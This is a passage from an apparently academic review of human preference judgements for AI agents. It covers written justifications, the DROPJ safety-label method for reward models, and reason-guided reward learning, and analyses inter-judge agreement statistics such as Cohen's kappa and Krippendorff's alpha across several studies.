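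Neither result transfers directly to agents. Wu's workers could see only one answer when they wrote their reasons. BEDD's form kept both videos and the judge's choice on the page, so the judge could check them while writing. Nobody seems to have tried swapping videos of agents, and we don't know whether people remember a five-minute video better or worse than a paragraph.

The finding that people can write a convincing reason for a choice they never made does transfer. Reasons given after undetected swaps were as long as genuine ones and took as long to write. So a minimum length like BEDD's 100 characters can discourage judges from skipping the question, but it can't separate true reasons from invented ones.

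### Does asking for a reason change the choice?

Explaining a choice, even honestly, might make the choice worse. Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler tested this in *Thinking Too Much* (1991) with 49 students and five strawberry jams, which experts at the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked from very good to very bad. Half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it. The others wrote about something unrelated before rating the jams. The second group's ratings had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.11 for the students who had analysed their reasons. Wilson and Schooler argue that people focus on qualities that are easy to put into words, even if these had little to do with their original preference.

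Experiments with crowd workers, however, suggest that giving reasons can improve judgements. In *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell and colleagues collected about 10,000 judgements of whether web pages were relevant to a search, and asked workers to support their judgements with a short extract from the page. The judgements became more reliable, and workers who had some practice needed almost no extra time. In *Cicero* (2018), workers who disagreed argued about the answer in a live discussion, which made their answers to difficult questions more accurate.

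These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two groups did different tasks. A worker who copies a sentence from a web page has to look for evidence, and may notice that the page doesn't answer the search. A student explaining a taste in jam has nothing to check the explanation against. The measures of success also differ, because a web page can be plainly irrelevant, but a student who disagrees with experts about jam isn't necessarily wrong.

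Agent tasks call for judgements of both success and taste, and asking for written reasons may improve the first but harm the second. A judge who has to explain why one animal pen is better may look again and notice a gap in the fence. A judge comparing waterfalls might instead reward height or width over beauty, because size is easy to describe.

Writing a reason can also affect later choices. Wu cites experiments in which people who were given the face they had not chosen went on to prefer it in later rounds. A judge who has just written that smooth movement looks human may start looking for it in every video. Evaluators often pay one person to judge many pairs, so this could affect much of a dataset.

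No experiment seems to have tested how asking for reasons affects judgements of agents. BEDD can't show this because its form always required a reason. A simple test would be to leave the reason box off a random half of the forms, then compare how often judges agree within each group and whether the two groups rank the agents in the same order.

### Asking for evidence

Until someone runs that test, it seems safer to ask judges what they saw than why they preferred one agent. In a final study, Li and colleagues had 30 judges watch videos of agents repairing damage on a computer. Before choosing, each judge had to describe what each agent had completed, ignoring failed attempts. One judge chose the faster agent after reporting that both had sent the same kind of correction, one at 0:13 and the other at 0:19, which anyone with the videos can check.

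However, the instructions also shaped what the judges wrote. This judge was applying a rule in the instructions to prefer the faster agent if the outcomes were identical. The instructions also listed the eight dimensions from the earlier study, and another judge repeated that list almost word for word, praising an agent for its "comprehensiveness, success, speed of implementation, long term resolution" and lack of side harm. Reasons like these can show that a judge followed the instructions, but they are poor evidence of what people care about without prompting. An evaluator who wants to discover new criteria should first collect reasons from judges who haven't seen the list, then show it only to later judges.

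Chatbots make it harder to use written reasons to check whether judges paid attention. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model when paid to summarise medical abstracts. That was a writing task, and nobody seems to have measured chatbot use among people who judge agents. BEDD's judges wrote their reasons between November 2022 and January 2023, just as ChatGPT appeared. ChatGPT could not watch videos then, so a judge who used it would still have had to supply the details of what the videos showed.

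Models can now describe videos, so an accurate, detailed reason no longer proves that a person watched. Wu disabled copying and pasting on the form, which stops the easiest kind of cheating, though a worker can still retype a chatbot's text. Recording how much of each video the judge played would also help, since it doesn't depend on anything the judge writes.

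## Can justifications improve what an agent learns?

A reward model can also train on the judges' reasons along with their choices, without a person having to read them. For example, a judge who rejects a clip of a car can say whether the car left the road or was just slower, which might teach the agent which mistakes matter most.

The most detailed test is in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method called DROPJ. Its justifications are structured rather than written. Judges mark each of two clips safe or unsafe, and state a preference only if both are safe.

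### How DROPJ works

The agent drives a car around a track in a simple game seen from above. Training and driving take four steps:

1. The researchers played the game 600 times, mostly with care but sometimes badly on purpose. They used the recordings to train a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what will happen after each action.
2. A person drove inside the world model for ten episodes of about 30 seconds each, deliberately visiting unsafe places such as the grass.
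3. Software cut random pairs of short clips from these drives. A judge answered the questions about each pair, and a reward model learned from the answers.
4. The finished agent drove in the original game. Every four steps, it used the world model to imagine 15 possible sequences of actions, added up the reward that the reward model predicted for each, and began the best one.

The game gives 10 points for each new patch of road and takes away one for each step on the grass or kerb. The researchers used this score, called the return, only to measure the results.

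In the third step, software turns the judge's answers into a label between 0 and 1:

| First clip | Second clip | Preference | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | Not asked | 1 |
| Unsafe | Safe | Not asked | 0 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Not asked | 0.5 |
| Safe | Safe | First | 0.75 |
| Safe | Safe | Second | 0.25 |
| Safe | Safe | Equal | 0.5 |

In one pair, the first car barely moves while the second takes a turn well. Both stay on the road, so the judge marks both safe. The judge prefers the second car, which gives a label of 0.25. If the second car had cut across the grass, the judge would have marked it unsafe, and the label would have been 1, favouring the first car.

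With ordinary comparisons, every clear preference gets a label of 1 or 0, whatever the reason for it. DROPJ keeps those labels for the safety answers and weakens all the others.

The rule also discards some information. A car with one wheel on the kerb and a car far off the track in a field both count as unsafe, so the pair gets a label of 0.5. A judge who would accept a brief touch of grass for a much faster lap cannot record that preference, because the safe clip wins automatically.

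### Why the label makes a difference

The label takes the place of μ₁ in the reward-model loss described earlier, and μ₂ is 1 minus the label. Write d for the gap between the two clips' total predicted rewards, P for the predicted probability that the first clip wins, and μ for the label. The slope of the loss with respect to d is then P − μ. The loss is lowest where this is zero, which means P = μ and

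d = ln(μ / (1 − μ))

For a label of 0.75, the best gap is ln 3, or about 1.1. For a label of 1, there is no best gap, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows:

| Gap in predicted reward | Chance that the first clip wins | Loss if the label is 0.75 | Loss if the label is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1.1 | 75% | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 99% | 1.26 | 0.01 |

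Training therefore keeps pushing the predicted rewards for road and grass apart. When both clips are safe and one is merely better, it stops once their predicted rewards differ by about 1.1. When the car later plans a corner, the predicted reward for speed is small compared with the predicted penalty for leaving the road.

Kazantzidis and colleagues present a theorem that reward models trained on safety justifications "prioritise safe behaviour over other performance objectives". Their proof relies on the slope of the loss. When the model is undecided (P = 0.5), the slope has a size of 0.5 for a safety answer, which is labelled 1, and 0.25 for an ordinary answer, which is labelled 0.75, so the safety answer changes the model twice as much.

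This is correct, but it doesn't guarantee safe behaviour, because it only describes single answers when the model is undecided. Once P reaches 0.9, a safety answer has a slope of only 0.1, while an ordinary answer has a slope of 0.15 in the opposite direction. The balance also depends on how many answers of each kind there are. With 50 safety answers and 450 ordinary ones, the ordinary answers would have more total influence even at the start (450 × 0.25 = 112.5, against 50 × 0.5 = 25).

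The researchers' own data had the opposite balance. Two judges went through 600 pairs. At least one of them answered 428, and 325 of those included an unsafe clip. The agent also adds up rewards over 15 steps, and the proof does not rule out several small gains outweighing one step on the grass. So we should expect DROPJ to make an agent safer in many cases, but only experiments can show whether it does in a particular one.

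### Safer driving at some cost

The researchers compared DROPJ with plain preferences and with preferences that allow ties. Each method used 500 comparisons:

| Method | Seconds per comparison | Total judging time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain preferences | 7.09 | about 59 minutes |
| Preferences with ties | 7.36 | about 62 minutes |
| Safety questions (DROPJ) | 7.88 | about 66 minutes |

The safety questions added less than a second per comparison, partly because the judge could skip the third question whenever a clip was unsafe.

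The DROPJ car drove on the grass less than the car trained on plain preferences (p = 0.0036) or the one trained with ties (p = 0.0215). It slowed down for corners, while the others often kept their speed, touched the grass and sometimes spun. This caution lowered its return relative to the car trained with ties (p = 0.0058), but not significantly relative to the car trained on plain preferences.

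The weights themselves seem to be the cause. When the researchers trained more models with different labels for safety and ordinary preferences, models with a higher safety label drove on grass less, whatever the label for ordinary preferences. Reducing the ordinary label from 0.75 to 0.6 made the car touch the grass slightly more often, probably because it drove worse in general.

A person also labelled single moments of driving as good, neutral or unsafe, which took only 1.66 seconds each. For the same total time, the comparison methods produced a much higher return, and DROPJ also drove on the grass less. But the researchers had fixed the value of a good moment at 10 and an unsafe one at −1, so the agent trained on these labels may have driven carelessly because of those values rather than the type of judgement.

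The evidence for DROPJ is encouraging but narrow. It comes from two versions of one driving game. One judge gave the main set of answers, although a second judge's answers also produced a car that stayed off the grass. The p-values compare ten drives by the best model from each method. They show that these particular cars drove differently, but they don't measure how often DROPJ would do better with answers from new judges.

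### What happens when judges make mistakes

The researchers also changed some answers at random, starting with 60% of the answers to pairs in which both cars stayed on the road. The DROPJ car's return fell somewhat and it still hardly touched the grass, while the cars trained without justifications got much worse. One reason is that reversing an ordinary DROPJ answer moves the label only from 0.75 to 0.25, while reversing an ordinary preference moves it from 1 to 0. The result also suggests that the DROPJ car learned to drive mainly from the safety answers, since the others can't have contained much useful information after so many changes.

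Mistakes about safety did far more harm. DROPJ was somewhat robust when up to 10% of the answers to pairs with an unsafe clip were wrong, but it broke down when more than about 15% were. The formula for the best gap helps explain this. If 15% of these answers are reversed, their average label drops from 1 to 0.85, and the best gap for similar pairs falls from unlimited to about 1.7, which is not much more than the 1.1 for an ordinary preference.

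A project that uses these labels should therefore spend its checking time on the safety questions. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest finding likely mistakes by training several reward models on already checked answers and having each predict the label for every new pair. If the average prediction is far from the judge's answer, or the predictions conflict with each other, the software prompts the judge to look again. In a preliminary test on deliberately corrupted answers, this method easily caught obvious oversights.

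### Several kinds of danger

A second version of the game adds other cars and potholes, which slow the car down. The judge now chooses a clip and names the most serious problem in either one. Each problem has its own label, but if a car hits another while on the grass, only the collision label counts. These comparisons took slightly longer (9.07 seconds each with all three dangers), and the researchers used 1,500 of them instead of 500.

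The original approach worked well when there were potholes but no other cars. Labels of 1 for both dangers and 0.75 for everything else reduced driving on grass and into potholes compared with using 1 throughout. They also raised the return, partly because the car got stuck less often.

The researchers could then favour one danger over the other. With a label of 1 for grass and 0.95 for potholes, the car almost never left the road but hit more potholes. With the labels swapped, it kept well away from potholes, even if that meant driving on the grass. The labels differ by only 0.05, but 0.95 corresponds to a best gap of 2.9 and 1 to an unlimited one.

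The full game, with grass, potholes and other cars, was harder to control. Labelling preferences about these three dangers 1 and all others 0.75 led to fewer collisions than labelling every preference 1, but more driving on grass and through potholes. This is a counterexample to the theorem, since safety had the higher label but two of the three kinds of safety got worse. The researchers explain that some preferences labelled as ordinary were about danger. A judge might reject a clip because the car was heading for an obstacle, but if the clip ended before the collision, the preference counted as ordinary. Lowering the label for ordinary preferences therefore also reduced the weight of these preferences about danger.

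The dangers also affected each other. When the researchers lowered the label for collisions from 1 to 0.98, the car hit more cars, as expected, but also slightly more potholes, because the other cars were pushing it into them. Anyone who uses several labels should therefore measure every kind of accident after changing any one label.

### Grading preferences without reasons

A soft label is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses the strength of a preference. Christiano and colleagues already used one when they gave segments judged equal a label of 0.5. DROPJ uses the judge's reason to set how soft each label is, but a judge could also give the strength directly.

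Cao, Wong and Lin (2020), in *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested graded answers with five simulated robots. A judge could in principle enter any number from 0 to 1, such as 0.87, but in the experiments a program that knew the true reward took the judge's place. With 1,400 graded answers, the agents earned more reward than with 1,400 fixed answers on four of the robots and about the same on the fifth, a one-legged hopper. On the swimming robot, the reward was about 350 instead of 300.

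The researchers wanted these labels to express how much better one clip is than the other, but the formula uses only the winning clip's reward. The label is therefore close to 1 when two excellent clips are almost equal, and close to 0.5 when a poor clip beats a terrible one. As a result, the labels also gave the reward model information about how good the winner was in absolute terms, which an ordinary comparison doesn't contain.

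It isn't clear that people could do the same, since one judge might give 0.87 where another would give 0.7. The question of whether a car left the road has a more definite answer, which is an advantage of DROPJ's approach.

### Reasons as tags

DROPJ uses the judge's reason only to set the strength of a preference, so the reward model never receives the reason itself. This caused problems when the researchers changed the colours in the game. The car coped when either the road or the grass changed colour, but drove much worse when both did. It had probably learned to stay on grey and avoid green. The judge had said that a clip was unsafe, but the label did not show that the colour was incidental.

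One way to give the reward model more information is to train it to predict people's reasons as well as their choices. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a simulated robot that has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. People compared 350 pairs of trajectories and ticked one or more reasons for each choice, such as a shorter path, smoothness or a safe distance from obstacles. The reward model predicted both the choice and the reasons from the same internal representation of the trajectories, which should help that representation capture the features the reasons refer to.

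The researchers also tested a penalty on predicted rewards that are very large or change suddenly from one step to the next. This is a form of regularisation, a standard way to keep a model from fitting its data too closely, and it needs no extra work from judges. The agents learned from the task's own reward plus the human reward, which the researchers multiplied by 0.1 or 0.2. The table gives the share of attempts that reached the goal without a collision, and how often three judges preferred the agent's trajectories in blind comparisons:

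| Reward model trained with | Success (0.1) | Preferred (0.1) | Success (0.2) | Preferred (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 66.7% | 33.1% | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 65.4% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Choices and penalty | 75.0% | 68.3% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| Choices, reasons and penalty | 78.3% | 67.2% | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Reasons clearly helped compared with choices alone, but the penalty helped at least as much and took no human time. Once the penalty was in place, adding reasons raised the success rate at one setting and lowered it at the other. Reasons increased the robot's distance from obstacles in every comparison, so they may have improved safety in ways the success rate doesn't measure.

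With only four test scenes, small differences in this table mean little. The main lesson for designing such experiments is that the choice of baseline matters. If Nayak and colleagues had compared reasons only with plain choices, tags would have looked like the obvious solution to a problem that a simple mathematical penalty solves about as well.

### Reasons in ordinary language

A fixed list of tags can leave out the reason a judge has in mind. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) argues that simple left-or-right preferences are ambiguous and noisy, and proposes learning from freeform preferences instead.

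Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, combine each choice with a sentence explaining it. Their method, ReCouPLe, addresses reward models' reliance on incidental features such as colour. Suppose a robot arm has to pick up the larger of two cubes, and the larger one is red in every training example. A reward model that relies on redness can predict every training choice correctly, but it will be wrong when the larger cube is blue. The sentence "the cube is larger" identifies size as the relevant feature.

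ReCouPLe represents each trajectory as a list of numbers, φ, and uses a language model to turn the reason into another list, ψ. It then splits φ into a part that points in the same direction as ψ and a remainder:

φ_reason = (φ · ψ / |ψ|²) ψ

φ_rest = φ − φ_reason

Each part contributes to the predicted reward. Training requires the first part to explain the judge's choice. The strict version of the method also penalises the model if the remainder contributes different rewards to the two trajectories. If redness belongs to the remainder, the model can no longer use it to explain the choice. A looser version only encourages the stated reason to account for more of the difference in reward than the remainder does.

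The researchers trained reward models on images of the cubes, then swapped the colours. The table shows how often each model gave the higher reward to the correct trajectory when the task was to pick up the larger cube:

| Method | Familiar colours, two tasks | Swapped, two tasks | Familiar colours, four tasks | Swapped, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 87% | 17% | 87% | 53% |
| Reasons as an extra prediction | 85% | 29% | 87% | 81% |
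| ReCouPLe, strict version | 98% | 71% | 98% | 96% |

Without reasons, the model trained on two tasks did much worse than guessing once the colours changed, so it had learned the colour rather than the size. Training on four tasks, in which the larger cube was not always the same colour, helped even without reasons. ReCouPLe helped more, especially with only two tasks.

The gains were much smaller where nothing misleading had changed. In a second set of robot tasks, ReCouPLe did no better overall than the other methods on the tasks it had trained on, and slightly worse on one task, pushing an object past a wall. On a new task, its accuracy was 66%, compared with 55% when training used choices alone. Reasons seem most useful when an agent will face conditions that its training examples don't cover.

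Judges may not need to explain every choice. In a version of the cube test that used measurements instead of images, ReCouPLe was 78% accurate with swapped colours when only a quarter of the comparisons included a reason. A model trained on that task alone, without reasons, was 54% accurate.

However, a program wrote all of these reasons. It chose the better trajectory and generated an explanation from the features that made it better. Human reasons may be less reliable, since some people in Wu's experiment defended an answer they had rejected. If a judge prefers a trajectory because it is smooth but writes that it was fast, ReCouPLe will train the reward model to value speed. A false reason could therefore do more harm than no reason, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real explanations may be noisy.

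### Learning from what people actually wrote

The best evidence on human-written justifications comes from comparisons of chatbot answers, not agent behaviour. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), three to five people compared each pair of answers. They rated one as slightly better, better or much better than the other, with no option for a tie, and explained their choice in writing. The explanations averaged 483 characters, more than twice the length of BEDD's. The researchers removed pairs on which people disagreed too much, leaving 7,118.

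They then trained a language model to write a justification like the human ones, followed by its choice. They trained another copy to give only the choice. Both took RewardBench, a test in which a model has to pick the better of two answers:

| What the model learned to write | Overall | Easy chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice only | 90.0 | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 |
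| Justification and choice, up to three justifications per pair | 88.1 | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 |
| Justification and choice, one per pair | 86.1 | 96.1 | 71.7 | 89.5 | 87.2 |

Learning to write justifications made the model worse overall, with the largest loss in mathematics and programming. It improved only in hard chat, where it has to distinguish a great answer from a good one. The researchers note that this is the category closest to their data. Several people's reasons for the same choice were more useful than one person's, perhaps because they showed the model more than one way to reach the answer.

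Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns why one answer is better more effectively on its own than from human explanations. The training method may also partly explain this result. The model had to reproduce the justification word by word, so it also learned people's phrasing, which does not help it judge answers.

The strength of the preferences was more useful. Reward models that score each answer reached 91.5 with the Bradley-Terry loss, and 92.7 when the researchers multiplied the loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to how strongly people preferred the winner. This weighting makes strong preferences count for more but, unlike DROPJ's labels, doesn't limit the gap for weak ones. The best model scored 94.1 without using any written reasons. It learned first from people's separate ratings of each answer and then from these weighted comparisons.

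Later work found a better use for written reasons. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) limited people to one or two sentences, and the average length fell to 215 characters. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) converts these reasons into checklists of separate points. The reward model writes its own reasoning and earns credit for matching the human points, not their wording. This gave consistent gains over training on the final choice alone. The model still needed a reward for choosing correctly, because without one it learned to write good reasoning and then reach a verdict that contradicted it.

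The same approach might work for agents, since many of BEDD's written reasons could be split into points that a model could check against the video, such as "the left player never got up the mountain". It would be much harder to check a reason such as "just a feeling", which some judges gave when they had to tell a person from an agent.

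## How often do judges agree?

Nobody can check a reason like "just a feeling" against the video, but a second judge can compare the same pair. Across studies of agents, two judges agreed on between 59% and 100% of pairs. The researchers chose their pairs in different ways and asked different questions about them, so these percentages are hard to interpret without those details.

### Six judges and 150 pairs of conversations

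Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) give the fullest account in *PADMÉ*. They studied customer-service agents for airlines, banks, shops and telecom companies, with a language model playing the customer. For each task, another model wrote hidden instructions for the agent to do badly, acceptably or well on one criterion. The same agent then attempted the task twice, with a different instruction each time. For friendliness, the agent might be told to be cold and brief in one attempt, and warm and comforting in the other.

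Judges compared each pair on only one criterion, and there were 50 pairs for each:

- friendliness, meaning warmth and consideration, whether or not the agent solved the problem
- communication clarity, meaning how easily the customer could follow the agent
- task resolution, meaning whether the agent settled the customer's actual problem (correctly refusing a forbidden request counts)

The judges were three software engineers and three computer science researchers, all of whom had built language-model agents or used them to write software. They worked at the same company as the researchers who ran the study, four of them as interns. They formed two panels of three, and each panel judged a different set of 75 pairs. Each judge saw the definition of the criterion, the agent's tools, the company's policy and both conversations, but not the hidden instructions. They had to choose one conversation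 and say whether they were guessing, leaning or certain.

| Judges | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Agreement when both were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel 1, first and second | 81.3% | 0.63 | 85% |
| Panel 1, first and third | 65.3% | 0.32 | 75% |
| Panel 1, second and third | 70.7% | 0.41 | 83% |
| Panel 2, first and second | 66.7% | 0.34 | 81% |
| Panel 2, first and third | 65.3% | 0.27 | 68% |
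| Panel 2, second and third | 56.0% | 0.12 | 73% |
| Mean | 67.6% | 0.35 | 78% |

All three judges agreed on 77 of the 150 pairs, or 51%. Three people tossing coins would all agree 25% of the time. The 67.6% comes from the same votes, but it is the average agreement between any two judges. With only two options, every vote that isn't unanimous splits two to one, which leaves one agreement out of a possible three. The average is therefore 0.513 + 0.487 / 3 = 0.676. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for several judges described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), also counts a two-to-one split as a third.

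Krippendorff's alpha for all 150 pairs was 0.350, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.45. It was 0.451 for the first panel and 0.240 for the second, although both had similar judges and the same instructions. With only one panel, the result could have been either 0.451 or 0.240.

Judges agreed more when they were certain. Alpha was 0.545 on the 41 pairs where all three judges were certain and 0.270 on the other 109, so asking for confidence after each answer seems useful. But two judges who were both certain still disagreed about one time in five, and keeping only the pairs where all three were certain would discard 73% of the data.

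### Agreement in other studies

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher agreement. It introduces Plan-RewardBench, which tests how well reward models compare the trajectories of agents that use software tools. Two people each chose the better trajectory in 291 pairs. Their kappa was 0.71 for complex planning, 0.75 for recovering from errors, 0.81 for tasks where the available tools were no help, and 0.86 for refusing unsafe requests. If the answers split evenly between the two sides, these values correspond to agreement on about 86% to 93% of pairs.

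However, the pairs had already passed several filters:

1. Three automated judges scored each trajectory from 1 to 5.
2. If their scores were two or more points apart, or they disagreed about a serious fault, an automated review looked at the trajectory again. The researchers discarded cases that were still ambiguous.
3. Software paired a high-scoring trajectory with one that scored at least a point lower.
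4. An automated judge compared the two directly, and the researchers kept the pair only if it preferred the one with the higher score.

The two people therefore saw only pairs on which automated judges had already answered consistently. Their agreement shows that the benchmark's labels are reliable, which is what Wang and colleagues wanted to check, but not how often people would agree about two attempts picked at random.

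*RideWay* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) asked judges a narrower question about agents that book car rides in Chinese. An automated panel had already decided that both agents completed the task, so the judges only had to say which was more efficient or call a tie. They were told to ignore tone and politeness and look only for detours, such as repeated searches or unnecessary questions.

Two judges agreed on 18 of the 23 pairs (78.3%, kappa 0.658) in which the agents differed only in how many tool calls they made, such as searches for a pickup point. They agreed on all 17 other pairs, in which the agents differed in how many messages they sent the user. Because the first set has only 23 pairs, the 95% interval around 78.3% runs from about 58% to 90%, so that result is compatible with the average in PADMÉ.

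In *R2S-Eval* (2026), three people compared videos of robots and chose the one that performed better. In *ReFigBench* (2026), people compared scientific figures that AI systems had rebuilt as editable PowerPoint slides, so they judged the outcome rather than the trajectory.

| Study | What judges compared | Judges per pair | Pairs | How the pairs were selected | Agreement between two judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
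| Chang and colleagues | Customer-service conversations, on one criterion | 3 | 150 | Sample taken before filtering | 67.6% (kappa 0.35) |
| Wang and colleagues | Trajectories of tool-using agents, with rules for each type of task | 2 | 291 | Automated judges had removed unclear pairs | Kappa 0.71 to 0.86 |
| Han and colleagues | Efficiency in booking rides | 2 | 23 | Both succeeded, different number of tool calls only | 78.3% (kappa 0.66) |
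| Han and colleagues | Efficiency in booking rides | 2 | 17 | Both succeeded, different number of messages | 100% |
| *R2S-Eval* | Robot videos from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks | 3 | 200 | One third each: both succeeded, both failed, one succeeded | About 86% (78.5% unanimous) |
| *R2S-Eval* | Robot videos from simulations of real tasks | 3 | 200 | Same mix | About 87% (80.0% unanimous) |
| *ReFigBench* | Finished figures | 2 or more | 154 | All pairs with more than one judge | 59.1% |

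The robot figures are high, but a third of those pairs compare a success with a failure, which is easy to judge. Even if the judges were unanimous on all 67 such pairs in LIBERO, they must also have been unanimous on 90 of the other 133 (68%) to reach their total of 157. So people seem to agree fairly well about which of two robots moved better even when both succeeded or both failed.

Agreement is lower on some related tasks. Li and colleagues' judges compared plans for repairing damage and had a kappa of 0.15. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), people compared two computer-generated videos of a robot with a real one, judging the quality of the video and not the robot's skill, and their kappa was about 0.4. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reported an alpha of 0.25 for text answers.

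### What raises and lowers agreement

Judges agree more easily when the difference in quality is large. In *EZCAM* (Lan, Qin and colleagues, 2026), an agent moved a camera through a three-dimensional scene to find a good photograph. In 1,590 blind comparisons, 106 people preferred its pictures to those of the best rival 93.8% of the time. If this share were the same for every pair of pictures, two people drawn at random would agree 88% of the time (0.938² + 0.062²), and they would agree more often if it varied between pairs.

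*ReFigBench* shows the same effect within one study. When an automated judge's scores for two figures were less than two points apart, it matched people's choices about half the time. When the gap was more than ten points, it matched 87.0% of them. The automated judge measures quality only roughly, but people choosing at random could hardly have agreed with it so often on the wide gaps.

The criterion also matters. In PADMÉ, the majority preferred the agent with the better instruction in 90% of the pairs on friendliness, 68% on task resolution and 62% on clarity. These figures show how often the majority's choice matched the instructions, rather than how often judges agreed with each other, and it may be easier for an agent to act friendly on request than to solve a problem on request. Still, it is surprising that task resolution, which sounds the most factual, scored so much lower than friendliness.

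The likely reason is that both agents often had the same outcome. Chang and colleagues ran a program that checks whether the agent made the right changes to the company's records. It gave both agents the same score in 271 of the 329 pairs on task resolution in their final dataset. In those pairs, judges had to decide which of two failures came closer to solving the problem, or which of two successes was more complete. A precise definition of a criterion doesn't help much if the two agents don't clearly differ on it.

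Text comparisons suggest that people agree more easily on surface features. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.69 for form but only 0.45 for meaning. The trajectories in Plan-RewardBench loosely fit this pattern, since it is easier to see whether an agent refused a dangerous request than whether it planned well.

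The effect of training is harder to assess because no study of agents seems to have varied it alone. PADMÉ's judges knew the technology well and still had a kappa of only 0.35. Those who compared robot videos in *Persistent Robot World Models* had at least a master's degree and received hints on what to look for, but only reached 0.4. Detailed rules probably help more than qualifications. Under Wang and colleagues' rules, for example, an agent gets the lowest score if it claims to have used a tool that it never called. A judge can check this in the record.

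People may also agree more when they check a specific claim than when they choose between two attempts. In *Counsel* (2026), three people checked automated judges' assessments of agent trajectories, and their agreement (alpha) was about 0.78.

Removing hard cases can raise agreement even if the judges' answers stay the same. Suppose two judges agree on 95% of 60 clear pairs and half of 40 close ones. Their overall agreement is 77%, which gives a kappa of 0.54 if the answers split evenly. Dropping the close pairs raises kappa to 0.90.

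Filtering doesn't always have this effect. Chang and colleagues also used automated judges to remove pairs in which the intended winner didn't seem better. This left 104 of the 150 pairs and raised the share in which the human majority chose the intended winner from 73% to 85%. But alpha among the human judges rose only from 0.350 to 0.383. The filter removed many pairs with a wrong label, but not the pairs that people found hard. So we can't assume that filtering explains all of the difference between PADMÉ and Plan-RewardBench. Clearer rules and wider gaps in quality may account for much of it.

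Combining several criteria in one statistic can also raise measured agreement. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports a Fleiss's kappa of 0.54 for ratings of an agent's answers on all criteria together, which is higher than the average for the separate criteria. If all the judges give high marks for one quality and low marks for another, the combined statistic counts this as agreement, even if they disagree about which answers are better.

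### How 99.5% agreement can give a kappa of zero

Kappa can be low even when judges almost never disagree. In *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026), two people checked the materials for a chatbot test. The test describes pairs of situations, and a chatbot has to decide in which of them a user's known preference applies. These materials are not trajectories, but kappa is calculated the same way.

One question was whether each pair of situations was properly controlled. The first person accepted all 200 pairs and the second accepted 199. They agreed on 199 out of 200, or 99.5%. The agreement expected by chance is

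P_e = 1 × 0.995 + 0 × 0.005 = 0.995

so kappa is (0.995 − 0.995) / (1 − 0.995) = 0. Someone who accepts everything will agree with the second person 99.5% of the time without reading anything.

The same two people also judged whether the preference applied in each of 400 situations. They agreed 99.25% of the time, slightly less than before, but kappa was 0.985. The preference applied in about half the situations, so chance agreement was only about 50%.

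| Question | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the preference apply? | 99.25% | about 50% | 0.985 |
| Is the pair properly controlled? | 99.5% | 99.5% | 0 |
| Is the request natural and answerable? | 97.75% | 97.77% | −0.010 |
| Is the preference still valid? | 100% | 100% | undefined |

On the third question, one person rejected three situations and the other rejected six, with none in common. On the last question, both people accepted everything, so the formula divides zero by zero.

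The two people may have judged carefully and still got a kappa of zero here, because nearly perfect materials would leave them almost nothing to disagree about. But their high percent agreement doesn't show that they could recognise a faulty item. Agent evaluations have this problem whenever a form asks about something rare, such as whether the agent attacked a villager. *Graph2Counsel* (2026) had experts compare simulated counselling sessions. On safety, it reported percent agreement instead of alpha because unsafe sessions were so rare.

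That percentage hides the cases that matter most. It would be more informative to report agreement on the rare answer alone:

agreement on the rare answer = 2 × (items both flagged) / (items the first flagged + items the second flagged)

For the requests in *PairPref*, this is 2 × 0 / (3 + 6) = 0. Nine flags are too few for a firm conclusion, so the evaluator should add known bad examples and see whether both judges catch them.

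Kappa can also depend on how the analyst records the answers. In Lan and colleagues' photography study, suppose that for every pair of pictures, 93.8% of people prefer the new agent's. If the analyst records each answer as "new agent" or "rival", chance agreement is 88%, the same as the actual agreement, and kappa is 0. If the analyst records "left" or "right" and the software places the pictures at random, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.77. Recording the side makes more sense, because judges don't know which agent is which and couldn't agree 88% of the time without looking at the pictures.

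With two options and an even split between sides, kappa is twice the percent agreement minus one, so PADMÉ's 67.6% agreement gives a kappa of 0.35. When ties are allowed, chance agreement is usually lower. It was about 37% in Han and colleagues' study of tool calls, so 78.3% agreement gave a kappa of 0.66. The same agreement would have given 0.57 with two evenly split options.

### What a majority vote adds

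Many projects ask three people to judge each pair and keep the majority's choice. To see how much this could help, suppose one agent in each pair really is better, and each judge identifies it with probability p. Suppose also that judges make mistakes independently, and equally often whichever agent is better. Two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement A is

A = p² + (1 − p)²

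Solving for p, and assuming that judges are right more often than not, gives

p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

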